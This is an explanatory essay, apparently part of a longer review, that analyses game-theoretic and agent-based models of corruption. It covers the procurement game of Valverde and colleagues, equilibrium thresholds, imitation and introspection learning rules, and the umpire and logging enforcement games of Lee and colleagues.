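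| $c$ | Control probability | varied from run to run |

The variable $\phi$ is 1 if the outside body detects the corruption, which happens with probability $c$, and 0 otherwise. The payoffs are then as follows:

| Official | Contractor | Contractor receives | Official receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | $x$ | $\omega$ |
| Honest | Corrupt | $x[1+(1-\phi)\gamma-f]$ | $\omega+\theta f x$ |
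| Corrupt | Honest | $x(1-b)$ | $(1-\phi)(\omega+bx)$ |
| Corrupt | Corrupt | $x[1+(1-\phi-\delta)\gamma]$ | $(1-\phi)(\omega+\delta\gamma x)$ |

For an official on the average salary, the formulas give these amounts:

| Official | Contractor | Undetected: contractor, official | Detected: contractor, official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1.00, 0.500 | no corruption to detect |
| Honest | Corrupt | 1.00, 0.501 | 0.90, 0.501 |
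| Corrupt | Honest | 0.90, 0.600 | 0.90, 0 |
| Corrupt | Corrupt | 1.09, 0.510 | 0.99, 0 |

The payoff values contain several assumptions about corruption. An "honest" contractor is one who does not overcharge, but who still pays the bribe when the official is corrupt and does not get it back if the outside body catches the official. The bribe is therefore closer to extortion than to payment for a favour. A corrupt official also gains ten times as much from an honest contractor (0.1) as from a corrupt one (0.01).

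The penalties are also unequal. A corrupt official who is detected loses the whole salary for that round as well as the bribe, while a corrupt contractor loses only the surcharge. An honest official always spots the overcharge and fines the contractor, but the fine equals the surcharge, so the contractor breaks even unless the outside body also steps in.

### One round of the simulation

Each agent starts out honest or corrupt with equal probability. Each official draws a salary from a log-normal distribution, in which most people earn somewhat less than the mean and a few earn much more. The standard deviation of this distribution, $\sigma$, is the salary dispersion.

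Each agent also has a set of peers to learn from, called its neighbours. For a group size of $g_s$, the simulation picks $g_s-1$ neighbours at random from the agent's own side, so officials learn only from officials and contractors only from contractors. Valverde and colleagues give an example with four officials and a group size of three, in which official 1 might have officials 2 and 4 as neighbours, and official 2 might have officials 3 and 4. Being a neighbour need not be mutual, since official 1 can copy official 2 here but official 2 cannot copy official 1.

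A round then has two steps:

1. Each official in turn deals with a contractor picked at random from all 500, and both collect their payoffs.
2. Each agent picks one neighbour at random and compares payoffs. An agent who earned less adopts the neighbour's strategy, and otherwise keeps its own. All agents update at once.

The neighbours take no part in the deals. A group size of 40 does not mean that 40 people negotiate a contract, and it does not change the payoffs.

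### What the simulations found

Valverde and colleagues ran the model with different control probabilities, salary dispersions and group sizes, averaging each result over 10,000 random draws of the neighbour sets. Stronger control reduced corruption in both small and large groups, and control above a critical level eliminated it.

Salary dispersion mattered only in small groups. In groups of 2, the corrupt share of the population fell more slowly as control increased when the dispersion $\sigma$ was 0.25 or 0.5 than when it was 0.1. In groups of 50, the curves for all three dispersions were practically the same, which weakens the abstract's advice to combine large groups with small dispersion.

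Larger groups were more honest. Honest agents were the majority over a wider range of control probabilities and dispersions in groups of 40 than in groups of 2. The paper divides the results into three phases according to group size and control probability: systematic corruption, with more than half of agents corrupt; controlled corruption, with fewer than half; and no corruption. Groups of two needed the highest control probability to leave systematic corruption.

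Contractors were more corrupt than officials. With a group size of 2, most officials were honest over a much wider range of settings than most contractors were. Valverde and colleagues attribute this to the contractor setting the surcharge and keeping most of it. They add in their conclusions that the model has no penalty for corrupt contractors, but in their payoff table an honest official fines a corrupt contractor 0.1.

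They also infer from a fitted curve that above some level of salary dispersion, no amount of control can produce an honest majority. Under the model's rules, this fails when the control probability $c$ is 1. Every corrupt official then earns nothing in every round and turns honest on meeting any honest neighbour, however unequal the salaries are. Honest officials never earn less than a corrupt one, so they never change. Almost all officials, who make up half the population, therefore end up honest, and only a few honest contractors are needed for a majority. The limit can therefore apply only to some range of control probabilities below 1.

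### Who gains from being corrupt

The simulation shows only what copying leads to. The paper does not calculate what would be in each player's interest, though its payoff table contains everything needed to do so. The figures below assume that every official earns the average salary of 0.5 and that players care about their average payoff.

| Official | Contractor | Contractor's expected payoff | Official's expected payoff |
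|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | $1$ | $0.5$ |
| Honest | Corrupt | $1-0.1c$ | $0.501$ |
| Corrupt | Honest | $0.9$ | $0.6(1-c)$ |
| Corrupt | Corrupt | $1.09-0.1c$ | $0.51(1-c)$ |

An official who deals with honest contractors gains from extorting a bribe if $0.6(1-c)$ exceeds 0.5, which requires a control probability $c$ below about 0.167. Less frequent checks are enough to deter an official from sharing a surcharge with corrupt contractors, because the official then gains only if $0.51(1-c)$ exceeds 0.501, which requires $c$ below about 0.018.

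For a contractor, the calculation depends on how many officials are corrupt. Overcharging an honest official costs $0.1c$ on average. With a corrupt official, it raises the payoff from 0.9 to $1.09-0.1c$. If a share $q$ of officials is corrupt, the average gain from overcharging is

$$0.19q-0.1c,$$

which is positive once $q$ exceeds $c/1.9$. At a control probability of 0.1, overcharging pays as soon as 5.3 per cent of officials are corrupt. The contractor risks an expected loss of 0.01 with an honest official for an expected gain of 0.18 with a corrupt one, so even a small chance of meeting a corrupt official makes it worthwhile.

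When the control probability is below 0.018, officials do better by being corrupt whatever contractors do, and contractors then overcharge as well. Above 0.167, officials do better by being honest whatever contractors do, and contractors then have no reason to overcharge. Both ranges have a pure equilibrium, in which everyone in the same role makes the same choice.

Between the two thresholds, there is no pure equilibrium, because one side always gains by changing its strategy. If contractors are honest, officials gain by extorting bribes. If officials are corrupt, contractors gain by overcharging. Overcharging leaves too little for officials to take, so they do better by being honest, and contractors then do better if they stop overcharging.

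What remains is a mixed equilibrium, where both sides contain honest and corrupt players in proportions that leave neither type better off. Contractors are indifferent when $q=c/1.9$. Officials are indifferent when the corrupt share of contractors, $p$, satisfies

$$(1-c)(0.6-0.09p)=0.5+0.001p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{0.1-0.6c}{0.091-0.09c}.$$

| Control probability | Corrupt contractors | Corrupt officials | All corrupt agents |
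|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 3% | 42% |
| 0.10 | 49% | 5% | 27% |
| 0.15 | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table matches the paper's finding that contractors are more corrupt than officials. In equilibrium, most officials are honest once the control probability exceeds 0.018, but most contractors are honest only once it exceeds about 0.098. The table also shows the three phases: more than half of all agents are corrupt when the control probability is below about 0.019, fewer than half are corrupt between there and 0.167, and none are corrupt above that. These ranges come from the payoffs alone, without neighbour groups, unequal salaries or any simulation.

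The paper, however, gives the wrong reason for the difference between the sides. In the mixed equilibrium, 49 per cent of contractors are corrupt because officials are indifferent between honesty and corruption at that share. The contractors' own gains from overcharging do not appear in the formula for $p$. Those gains determine the share of officials who are corrupt, which is small because a few corrupt officials are enough to make contractors indifferent.

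In games with circular incentives, the size of the penalty for an offence is known not to affect how often people commit it. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens who may commit a crime and inspectors who may look for it. In the mixed equilibrium, the crime rate is the inspector's cost of inspecting divided by the reward for catching a criminal. The size of the penalty changes only how often inspectors inspect.

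In the procurement game, increasing the control probability from 0.02 to 0.15 cuts the corrupt share of contractors from 99 to 13 per cent but raises that of officials from 1 to 8 per cent. Tighter control makes overcharging riskier, so a larger share of officials must be corrupt to keep contractors indifferent between overcharging and charging honestly. Evaluators who looked only at officials would conclude that the audits had made corruption worse.

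Calculating the equilibrium mix does not show that players would ever reach it. They may settle there, circle around it or get stuck somewhere else, depending on how they learn.

### A public good game without a pool

The model that Valverde and colleagues call a public good game has no common pool, so nobody contributes and nothing is multiplied. Two honest players receive 1.50 between them, while two corrupt players who escape detection receive 1.60. The extra 0.10 is public money, but the deal makes no one in the model poorer. Without outside control, the simulated society is therefore richest when everyone is corrupt.

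This matters little for studying only how corruption spreads, but a great deal for working out how much harm corruption does, whether a reform is worth its cost, or whether officials and contractors would be better off if all of them were honest.

A shared cost is easy to add. Suppose that each surcharge comes out of a public budget, which the government would otherwise have spent on services worth $r$ times the money, and that all $N$ agents benefit equally from those services. Each surcharge that nobody recovers then costs every agent

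$$\frac{r\gamma x}{N}.$$

With a multiplier $r$ of 2 and 1,000 agents, one surcharge of 0.1 costs each agent 0.0002 and the whole population 0.2. If all 500 contractors overcharge, all officials are corrupt and there is no outside control, everyone loses 0.1. Contractors end up with 0.99 and officials with 0.41, compared with 1 and 0.5 in an honest society. But a single contractor who stopped overcharging would give up 0.19 and save only 0.0002, so contractors face the collective action problem expected in a public goods game. Universal corruption leaves contractors worse off only if $r$ is above 1.8, because each contractor earns 0.09 from it and loses $0.05r$.

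Experimenters have used the same structure in the laboratory. In *An Experimental Bribery Game*, Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) put nine pairs of players in a room. One member of each pair, the firm, could send money to the other, the official, who then chose between two options. The option that favoured the firm reduced the earnings of each of the 16 players outside the pair by 3 points, or 48 in total. With a transfer of 6 points, each member of a corrupt pair earned 48 points instead of 36 before losses to other pairs, a joint gain of 24. If all nine pairs did this, each player lost 24 points to the other pairs and finished with 24, less than the 36 they would have earned if everyone had been honest.

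A model can instead place all the harm on bystanders, as in the 15-player bribery game, which leaves the briber and the official with no common interest in honesty. The experiment in *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) has a single bystander bear the harm and, in one version, adds a monitor who can report bribery attempts at a cost.

However, adding the shared cost to the procurement model would not change the simulated level of corruption, no matter how large the cost. An agent decides whether to copy a neighbour by comparing their two payoffs, and a loss that falls equally on both does not change the difference. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) shows this for the ordinary public goods game. Each player's share of the pool cancels when two players compare payoffs, so the multiplier has no effect on how many people contribute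 under a common imitation rule that depends only on payoff differences.

To make the cost affect behaviour, the modeller could divide the population into districts that each bear their own losses and let agents copy people in other districts, so that corrupt districts look poor from outside. Or each agent could compare its payoff with what it would have earned from its alternative strategy, though its share of the damage would then have to be larger than 0.0002 to make any difference. With a multiplier of 2 and five pairs sharing the cost, that share would be 0.02.

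The remaining possibility is that people dislike harming others, but the evidence is mixed. Abbink and colleagues compared their game with a version in which corruption harmed nobody. Officials chose the firm's preferred option in 65.0 per cent of rounds with the harm and 64.5 per cent without it. Barr and Serra (2009), in *The effects of externalities and framing on bribery*, found that officials accepted fewer bribes when third parties lost more. Bribe offers also became rarer when the losses were high and the instructions described the game as petty corruption.

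### When copying follows the salary

The copying rule compares agents' total earnings for the round, and most of an official's earnings are salary. Suppose an honest official with a salary of 0.5 is compared with a corrupt neighbour who has a salary of 0.8 and took 0.01 from a surcharge. The neighbour earned 0.81, so the honest official becomes corrupt, although corruption contributed almost nothing to the difference. Conversely, a corrupt official with a salary of 0.5 who extorts a bribe and earns 0.6 in total turns honest when compared with an honest neighbour who has a salary of 0.8.

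The most an official can gain from a corrupt act is 0.1. If two officials draw their salaries at random, the salaries differ by more than 0.1 nearly half the time when the dispersion $\sigma$ is 0.1, and more than three quarters of the time when it is 0.5. At the higher dispersion, the better-paid official, unless caught by the outside body, therefore comes out ahead in most comparisons, whatever either of them did.

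Salaries do affect the real incentive to be corrupt, because they are what a corrupt official stands to lose. With honest contractors, an official on salary $\omega$ gains from corruption if

$$c<\frac{0.1}{\omega+0.1}.$$

The threshold is 0.286 for an official paid 0.25 and 0.091 for one paid 1. At a control probability of 0.1, the poorly paid official should be corrupt and the well-paid one honest. But if the poorly paid official copies the well-paid one, as the rule requires in that case, the poorly paid official's expected payoff falls from 0.315 to 0.25. In *Introspection dynamics*, Couto and colleagues (2022) object to imitation among unequal players in general because a strategy that earns one player a high payoff may be a bad choice for another. They propose that players instead compare what they earned with what they would have earned from another strategy of their own.

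Raising the dispersion of a log-normal salary distribution while holding its mean at 0.5 makes the typical official poorer. The median salary falls from 0.49 when $\sigma$ is 0.1 to 0.35 when it is 0.5, which raises the median official's threshold from 0.169 to 0.220. Some of the apparent effect of inequality may therefore be an effect of low pay. A modeller could separate the two by using a symmetric distribution, whose median stays the same as it widens. The distinction matters for policy, since a World Bank working paper, *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, found that higher pay could reduce corruption where public wages are fairly equal and increase it where they are very unequal.

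Contractors have no salary, but luck has a similar effect. Each official picks a contractor at random, so in an average round about 37 per cent of contractors get no contract, 37 per cent get one and 26 per cent get two or more. If profits add up over the round, as the description of the model suggests, a contractor with two contracts earns at least 1.8 and one with a single contract at most 1.09. In about 69 per cent of comparisons between two contractors, one has more contracts than the other, which almost entirely determines the outcome. In another 14 per cent, neither has a contract and nothing changes. Conduct can decide who copies whom only in the remaining one in six or so. Using the average profit per contract would remove most of this noise, but the modeller would still need a rule for contractors without contracts.

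Under this rule, it also makes no difference how much better the neighbour did. Suppose that every honest official earns 0.5 and that each official can copy any other. An honest official who looks at a corrupt one becomes corrupt unless the outside body has just caught the neighbour, so the chance of switching is $1-c$. A corrupt official who looks at an honest one becomes honest only after being caught, so the chance is $c$. Both kinds of comparison are equally common. Corruption therefore spreads among officials whenever $c$ is below 0.5, although it stops being in their interest at 0.167 at the latest. At a control probability of 0.3, for instance, it still spreads even though its expected payoff is at most 0.42, against 0.5 for honesty.

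Corruption brings frequent small gains and occasional large losses, but under "copy if better" a small gain prompts a switch as readily as a large loss. Schlag (1994), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, found that the best rule of this kind copies a more successful person with a probability proportional to how much better that person did. Under that rule, with honest contractors, the pull towards corruption is $0.1(1-c)$ and the pull towards honesty is $0.5c$. They balance at a control probability of one sixth, which is also the threshold at which corruption stops being profitable. With the same payoffs, replacing "copy if better" with "copy in proportion" therefore cuts the control probability needed to stop corruption from spreading among officials by two thirds.

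The modeller has to state both which payoff agents compare and how they respond to it. An online textbook on agent-based games, *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models*, treats these as separate settings in its software. One option has agents use the expected payoff of their strategy instead of what they actually earned. Using expected payoffs would remove much of the influence of individual salaries and of luck in winning contracts. Subtracting salaries before the comparison would deal with the pay gaps, but agents would still tend to treat a small gain and a large loss alike.

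### A group of people to copy

The model's best-known claim is that large groups are less corrupt, but a "group" here is a set of peers whose strategies an agent may copy, not the public that pays for the contract, a department that has to approve it, or a ring that splits the proceeds. Valverde and colleagues write that their result is in line with earlier work on small, isolated groups. *Partners in crime?* (Ferrali, 2020), one of the studies they cite, is about a different kind of group, coalitions of accomplices inside an organisation, and finds that making an organisation more connected may increase corruption.

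Their explanation is that agents in small groups know what their neighbours earn, whereas agents in large groups find it harder to know what others are doing. The rules contain no such difference. An agent sees the payoff of exactly one neighbour in each round, whether the group has 2 members or 50.

Group size can matter under these rules only if agents keep the same neighbours from round to round. If the simulation drew new neighbours every round, picking one person at random from a random set of 49 would be the same as having a single random neighbour, since both amount to picking one person at random from the whole population. Group sizes of 2 and 50 would then give identical results. Valverde and colleagues do not state outright that neighbours are fixed, but their description fits that reading, since it refers to drawing the sets once in each "realization" of the dynamics. They provide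 their code only on request, so anyone who rebuilds the model from the text should run it with both fixed and redrawn neighbours.

With fixed neighbours, a group size of 2 gives each official only one other official to learn from for the whole run. Suppose a corrupt official on 0.8 has an honest neighbour on 0.5. The corrupt official earns at least 0.81 in every round without detection and the neighbour never earns more than 0.501, so the corrupt official has a reason to change only if the outside body steps in. Two corrupt officials who have only each other as neighbours stay corrupt at any control probability, even 1, because neither has an honest official to copy.

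Half the officials are corrupt at the start, and about half of those have a corrupt neighbour, so about a quarter of all officials begin with nobody honest to copy. Most of them can still change later if their neighbour does. In a group of 40, nearly everyone starts with many honest neighbours, some of them better paid. The higher corruption found in small groups may therefore be due in large part to officials who started corrupt and never had an honest neighbour to copy.

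Honest officials can get stuck in the same way. An honest official who earns 0.8 and whose only neighbour earns 0.5 will stay honest throughout the simulation, because the neighbour can never earn more than 0.6. So with little or no outside control, some officials who would turn corrupt in large groups might stay honest in small ones. Starting the simulation with 10 or 90 per cent of agents corrupt, instead of 50, would show how much of the group-size effect depends on agents getting stuck in their initial behaviour.

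The paper is also inconsistent about how group size affects corruption. According to its abstract and conclusions, corruption is lower in large groups than in small ones. Yet section 3.3 of the published version recommends "reducing the sizes of the groups of interacting agents" to reduce corruption, as this is usually cheaper than more control. The 2023 preprint contains the same advice. The paper's other results all support the abstract. Honest agents are the majority over a wider range in groups of 40 than in groups of 2, and groups of 2 need the most control to bring corruption below half. The recommendation in section 3.3 is therefore most likely a slip.

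## Choosing how players learn, and the cycles or lock-in that follow

Payoffs determine who would gain by changing strategy, while the learning rule determines who actually changes, how quickly, and on what information. In the procurement model, with the same payoffs but a different copying rule, a third as much control was enough to stop corruption from spreading among officials. The learning rule also affects whether corruption settles at one level, comes and goes in cycles, or gets stuck.

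### The main learning rules

Under the *best reply* rule, a player switches to the action with the highest payoff given what everyone else is doing now. The player must know the payoffs and what others are doing, but not what others earn. The rule suits a large contractor with lawyers and accountants, or a lone official who has no colleague in the same post to copy.

Copying takes less understanding of the game, but the player has to see what others earn. The simplest version is the procurement model's "copy if better". *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* defines a similar rule, "imitation of the best", as adopting the strategy of the highest earner among one's neighbours and oneself. Both rules ignore the size of the difference in earnings, so they suit people who can tell who is doing better but not by how much.

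Many models instead let the chance of copying rise with the gap. The usual choice is the Fermi formula, in which player X, who earns $P_X$, copies player Y, who earns $P_Y$, with probability

$$\Pr(X \to Y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s(P_X-P_Y)}}.$$

The number $s$ is the selection strength, which measures how much payoffs matter:

| Selection strength $s$ | Y earns 0.1 more | Y earns 0.5 more | Y earns 0.1 less |
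|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 62.2% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 99.3% | 26.9% |
| Very large | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last row is the "copy if better" rule. Under the rules in the other rows, players sometimes copy people who earn less than they do, which allows for mistakes and bad information. Only the product of $s$ and the payoff gap matters, so a modeller who switches payoffs from euros to cents without changing $s$ makes selection a hundred times stronger.

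The *replicator equation* describes copying in a population so large that luck averages out. If a share $x_i$ of players use strategy $i$ and earn $f_i$, while the population average is $\bar f$, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f).$$

Copying in proportion to the payoff gap leads to the replicator equation. The Fermi rule leads to the same equation when $s$ is small, except that strategies spread at a different speed. A model with two roles needs a set of equations for each role. The replicator equation is the best tool for finding thresholds by hand, but it cannot show a strategy dying out by chance, and a strategy that nobody uses at the start never appears.

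With *exploration*, players occasionally switch strategies at random, which can represent error, curiosity or the arrival of new staff. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) gives a formula that shows how exploration directly affects the results. Its players use introspection, a softened form of best reply in which each player compares its payoff with what its other strategy would have earned, and switches with the Fermi probability. In a linear public goods game where contributing one unit lowers a player's payoff by 0.6, a selection strength of 5 leaves 4.7 per cent of players contributing. If players also have a 5 per cent chance of switching to each strategy at random, the figure is 9.3 per cent, and exploration accounts for more than half of it. A small amount of honesty or corruption in a simulation may therefore come entirely from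 exploration.

*Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (2009) finds that when exploration is rare, cooperation is possible only if players may stay out of the public goods game, but that moderate exploration can produce high cooperation even when everyone has to play.

### Choosing between copying and self-comparison

Copying is a problematic assumption in models of corruption because officials hide their bribes. An honest customs officer may notice a colleague's new car but will rarely know how large the bribe was or which favour earned it. For best reply and introspection, the officer instead has to guess what a bribe would bring and how likely detection is. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* suggests using this difference in what the rules require people to know to find out which rules they follow, by varying the information available in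 an experiment or recording what participants ask to see.

Players' choices alone are a poor guide to how they learn. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* reports experiments in which players' choices matched the last choice of their highest-earning neighbour about 75 per cent of the time. But the highest earner was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be copying.

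The choice of learning rule matters most when copying a more successful player would lower the copier's own payoff. Suppose four players can each put one unit into a pool with a multiplier of 5. Each unit returns 1.25 to its giver, so everyone profits from contributing. If three contribute, each of them gains 2.75 and the free rider gains 3.75. A contributor who then copies the free rider gains only 2.5, while the free rider would have gained 4 by contributing. Copying therefore spreads free riding, even though it leaves everyone worse off, including the copier.

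Foster and colleagues prove in *The Cooperation Ceiling* that this holds generally. If every free rider always earns more than every contributor, and exploration favours neither strategy, then contributors under Fermi copying can never average more than half of the population, the share pure chance would produce. None of the 28,000 parameter settings they tried for Fermi copying produced an average above half. With introspection, the average was above half in 90 per cent of the settings where the multiplier was larger than the group size.

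The proof assumes that all players share one pool. If players can copy people in other groups, a contributor in a good group may earn more than a free rider in a bad one, and the limit no longer follows. Within a single pool, low cooperation under copying may be due to the learning rule rather than the incentives, which modellers can check by rerunning the model with introspection.

The learning rule can also decide which strategies survive. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* concerns extortioners, players who secure the larger share of any gain from cooperation. When players on a network learn by best reply, extortion becomes stable, and extortioners then help cooperators survive. Pairwise copying on a network leads to the same outcomes as in a population where anyone can meet anyone.

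### How trust lets corruption back in

In the umpire game of Lee and colleagues, copying would corrupt every umpire if players could not tell umpires apart, because bribes are extra income. Best reply would do the same. The 2019 model therefore lets players pay an information cost of 0.1 to learn whether their umpire is honest before the game starts. Players who pay are "prudent" and those who don't are "optimistic", which gives four strategies:

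- **Optimistic cooperators** play with any umpire and cooperate.
- **Prudent cooperators** check the umpire, walk away from a corrupt one, and otherwise cooperate.
- **Optimistic defectors** play with any umpire and cheat.
- **Prudent defectors** check the umpire, walk away from an honest one, and otherwise cheat.

The other values are the same as before: a benefit of 1, a cost of cooperating of 0.5, a fee and a bribe of 0.2 each, and a fine of 2. If either player walks away, there is no game and no fee. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, first under an honest umpire and then under a corrupt one.

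| | Partner: optimistic cooperator | Partner: prudent cooperator | Partner: optimistic defector | Partner: prudent defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic cooperator | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0 | −0.7 / −0.7 | 0 / −0.7 |
| Prudent cooperator | 0.2 / −0.1 | 0.2 / −0.1 | −0.8 / −0.1 | −0.1 / −0.1 |
| Optimistic defector | −1.2 / 0.6 | −1.2 / 0 | −2.2 / −0.4 | 0 / −0.4 |
| Prudent defector | −0.1 / 0.5 | −0.1 / −0.1 | −0.1 / −0.5 | −0.1 / −0.5 |

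Suppose that all umpires are corrupt. A prudent cooperator always walks away and loses only the information cost, so its payoff is −0.1 whoever the partner is. An optimistic defector gets 0 when a prudent cooperator walks away and −0.4 when the partner is another optimistic defector. If optimistic defectors make up a share $z$ of the players and prudent cooperators the rest, the two strategies earn the same when

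$$-0.4z=-0.1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z=0.25.$$

The players therefore settle at 25 per cent optimistic defectors and 75 per cent prudent cooperators. An optimistic cooperator would earn −0.175 in this population and a prudent defector −0.2, so neither strategy can spread. Nobody actually cooperates, because every pair that includes a prudent cooperator breaks up.

Corrupt umpires earn little here. They are paid only when two optimistic defectors meet, which happens in one pair out of 16. They then collect two fees and two bribes, 0.8 in total, which averages 0.05 per pair across all pairs. An honest umpire would keep every customer and collect two fees, 0.4 in total, from each pair. Honest umpires earn eight times as much, so other umpires copy them.

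In general, with fee $f$, bribe $B$ and information cost $h$, the share of optimistic defectors is $h/(f+B)$, and honest umpires earn more when

$$2f>\frac{2h^2}{f+B}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad h<\sqrt{f(f+B)}.$$

Here the limit on the information cost is 0.283. At a cost of 0.29, too few players would check, so corrupt umpires would earn more than honest ones (0.42 against 0.40) and the population would stay corrupt.

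Below the limit, honest umpires take over, and their fines eliminate the optimistic defectors. Prudent cooperators now earn 0.2 from each other, but an optimistic cooperator earns 0.3 because it doesn't pay for information that is always the same, so players stop checking.

Once all players are optimistic cooperators, honest and corrupt umpires both earn 0.4 per pair, since nobody cheats or offers a bribe. Any difference in their earnings then comes from players who explore other strategies. When an optimistic cooperator is paired with one of these players, an honest umpire earns 0.4 more than a corrupt one if that player is a prudent cooperator, 0.2 less if it is an optimistic defector, and 0.6 less if it is a prudent defector. If all three are equally common, corrupt umpires earn more on average.

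Players do not react at first, because cheating after a check beats trusting cooperation only when fewer than a third of umpires are honest, and cheating blindly does so only when fewer than a sixth are. Prudent defectors, who check before cheating, therefore spread first. As they meet one another more often, they pay for information, fees and bribes and get nothing back. Optimistic defectors do slightly better than prudent defectors, and prudent cooperators do much better, and the players return to the mixture of 25 and 75 per cent.

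At this stage of the cycle, a heavy fine delays cheating until the umpires have become much more corrupt. With a fine of 0.7 instead of 2, blind cheating is profitable once fewer than 60 per cent of umpires are honest, so optimistic defectors spread first.

### How much of the time umpires are honest

Lee and colleagues calculate the long-run balance for an extreme case. Umpires and players always copy the better earner, and exploration is so rare that each new strategy has spread or vanished before the next one appears. Suppose that there are $N$ umpires and that new strategies appear equally often on both sides. Averaged over time, honest umpires then outnumber corrupt ones by

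$$(19N+87):109.$$

For ten umpires, this ratio is 277 to 109, or 2.54, so on average 72 per cent of them are honest. A simulation with 50 players and ten umpires gave a similar ratio of 2.15.

The same calculation gives the share of time spent at each stage, listed here in the order of the cycle:

| Umpires | Players | Each player earns | Honest umpire would earn | Corrupt umpire would earn | Share of time |
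|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Optimistic cooperators | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 57.0% |
| Corrupt | Optimistic cooperators | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 7.8% |
| Corrupt | Prudent defectors | −0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.9% |
| Corrupt | Optimistic defectors | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 11.7% |
| Corrupt | 25% optimistic defectors, 75% prudent cooperators | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 4.1% |
| Honest | Prudent cooperators | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 14.8% |

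For the remaining time, less than 1 per cent, prudent cooperators face only corrupt umpires. Averaged over all these periods, players earn about 0.15 per game. Without umpires, everyone would cheat and earn 0, so in this model a society that keeps falling into corruption still does better than one with no enforcement.

Honesty is more common when there are more umpires. When all players are optimistic cooperators, honest and corrupt umpires do equally well, so a single corrupt umpire's strategy can take over only by chance, with probability $1/N$ among $N$ umpires. With 100 umpires, the ratio of honesty to corruption rises to 18. This effect comes from rare exploration and chance, so it is not evidence that large police forces are less corrupt.

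The ratio depends on how often umpires explore, but not on the fine, the bribe, the fee or the information cost, as long as the conditions for the cycle hold. If new strategies appear ten times as often among the umpires as among the players, the paper's fuller formula gives a ratio of 1.19 for ten umpires. If they appear a tenth as often, it gives 6.96.

This qualifies the paper's main policy conclusion, that transparency is the chief tool against corruption. In the rare-exploration case, the information cost has to be low enough for recovery to be possible, but lowering it further does not reduce the share of time that umpires are corrupt. Information costs of 0.25 and 0.01 both give a ratio of 2.54. Laboratory tests of transparency do not address this result, because they measure how people respond to information rather than how often a simulated population recovers.

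### When the cycles die down

The cycles shrink or disappear, and corruption settles at a steady level, when populations are large, exploration is frequent, selection is weak or information is expensive. Lee and colleagues show this in a simulation with 5,000 players, 1,000 umpires and a selection strength of 0.3. The run that cycled used a selection strength of ten billion. At a strength of 0.3, an umpire who earns 0.05 copies a colleague who earns 0.40 with a probability of 53 per cent. Earnings therefore barely affect whom the umpires copy, which helps explain why they no longer swing together from honesty to corruption.

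The two simulations differ in population size, exploration rate and selection strength. Adding exploration to the replicator equations isolates the effect of exploration. In a very large population, an exploration rate of 0.0001 produces a wide cycle, and raising the rate towards 0.07 shrinks the cycle until only a steady mixture remains.

Copying is not essential for the cycle. Lee and colleagues also find similar cycles with a single umpire, who has nobody to copy and takes the best option at each moment. This supports the explanation that checking stops being worthwhile once umpires are honest.

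The authors list many omissions. Their players know nothing about each other, their information about umpires is always correct, and an umpire who takes a bribe never punishes. The model also leaves out the superiors who can often punish real umpires. They also concede that fluctuating corruption is common around the world but that documented regular cycles are hard to find. They suggest that frequent exploration might have damped the cycles or, more likely, that chance, delays, geography and layers of government have blurred them.

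Both explanations are reasonable, but together they make the model hard to refute, because regular cycles would support it while steady corruption or irregular ups and downs would not count against it. The order of events would be a better test. If the model is right, people should stop checking on officials before bribery spreads, and honest officials should gain business before cheating declines.

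### Lock-in when enforcement is optional

In the umpire game, nobody can play without an umpire. An earlier model by Lee, Sigmund and colleagues, described in *Games of Corruption*, doesn't have this requirement and produces lock-in instead of cycles. Pairs of harvesters share a forest, and each harvester can log legally or illegally. If both agree, they can hire an enforcer, and each pays a fee of 0.2. The benefit, the cost of cooperating, the fine and the bribe are the same as in the umpire game.

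The model starts with five types of harvester, but two die out because they always do worse than another type. Of the three that remain, conditional cooperators agree to an enforcer and log legally if their partner also agrees. Committing defectors agree to an enforcer but then log illegally. Non-committing defectors refuse an enforcer and log illegally. Two harvesters without an enforcer both log illegally and earn 0.

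Whether legal logging spreads depends on the share $y$ of enforcers who are honest. A harvester who has hired an enforcer and then logs illegally saves 0.5 and pays a fine of 2 if the enforcer is honest or a bribe of 0.2 if not. Legal logging is better when

$$2y+0.2(1-y)>0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y>\tfrac{1}{6}.$$

Above one sixth, conditional cooperators take over. Below one sixth, committing defectors displace them, but then lose money to one another through fees, fines and bribes. Non-committing defectors, who pay nothing, then replace the committing defectors, leaving the forest unprotected.

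Enforcers also copy each other. Corrupt enforcers never earn less than honest ones, so the share of honest enforcers can only fall. It stops falling when nobody pays bribes any more, either because everyone logs legally or because nobody hires enforcers. Both outcomes are stable. Of 100 random starting points, 72 ended with legal logging and 28 without any enforcement. If enforcers did not learn, five sixths of the starting points would lead to legal logging, because the honest share would not fall before the system settled.

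The basic logging model differs from the umpire game in what players know about enforcers, as well as in making enforcement optional. In the umpire game, prudent cooperators move their business from corrupt umpires to honest ones. Harvesters in the basic logging model cannot tell enforcers apart, so when they stop hiring, honest enforcers lose as much as corrupt ones and have no way to win the business back.

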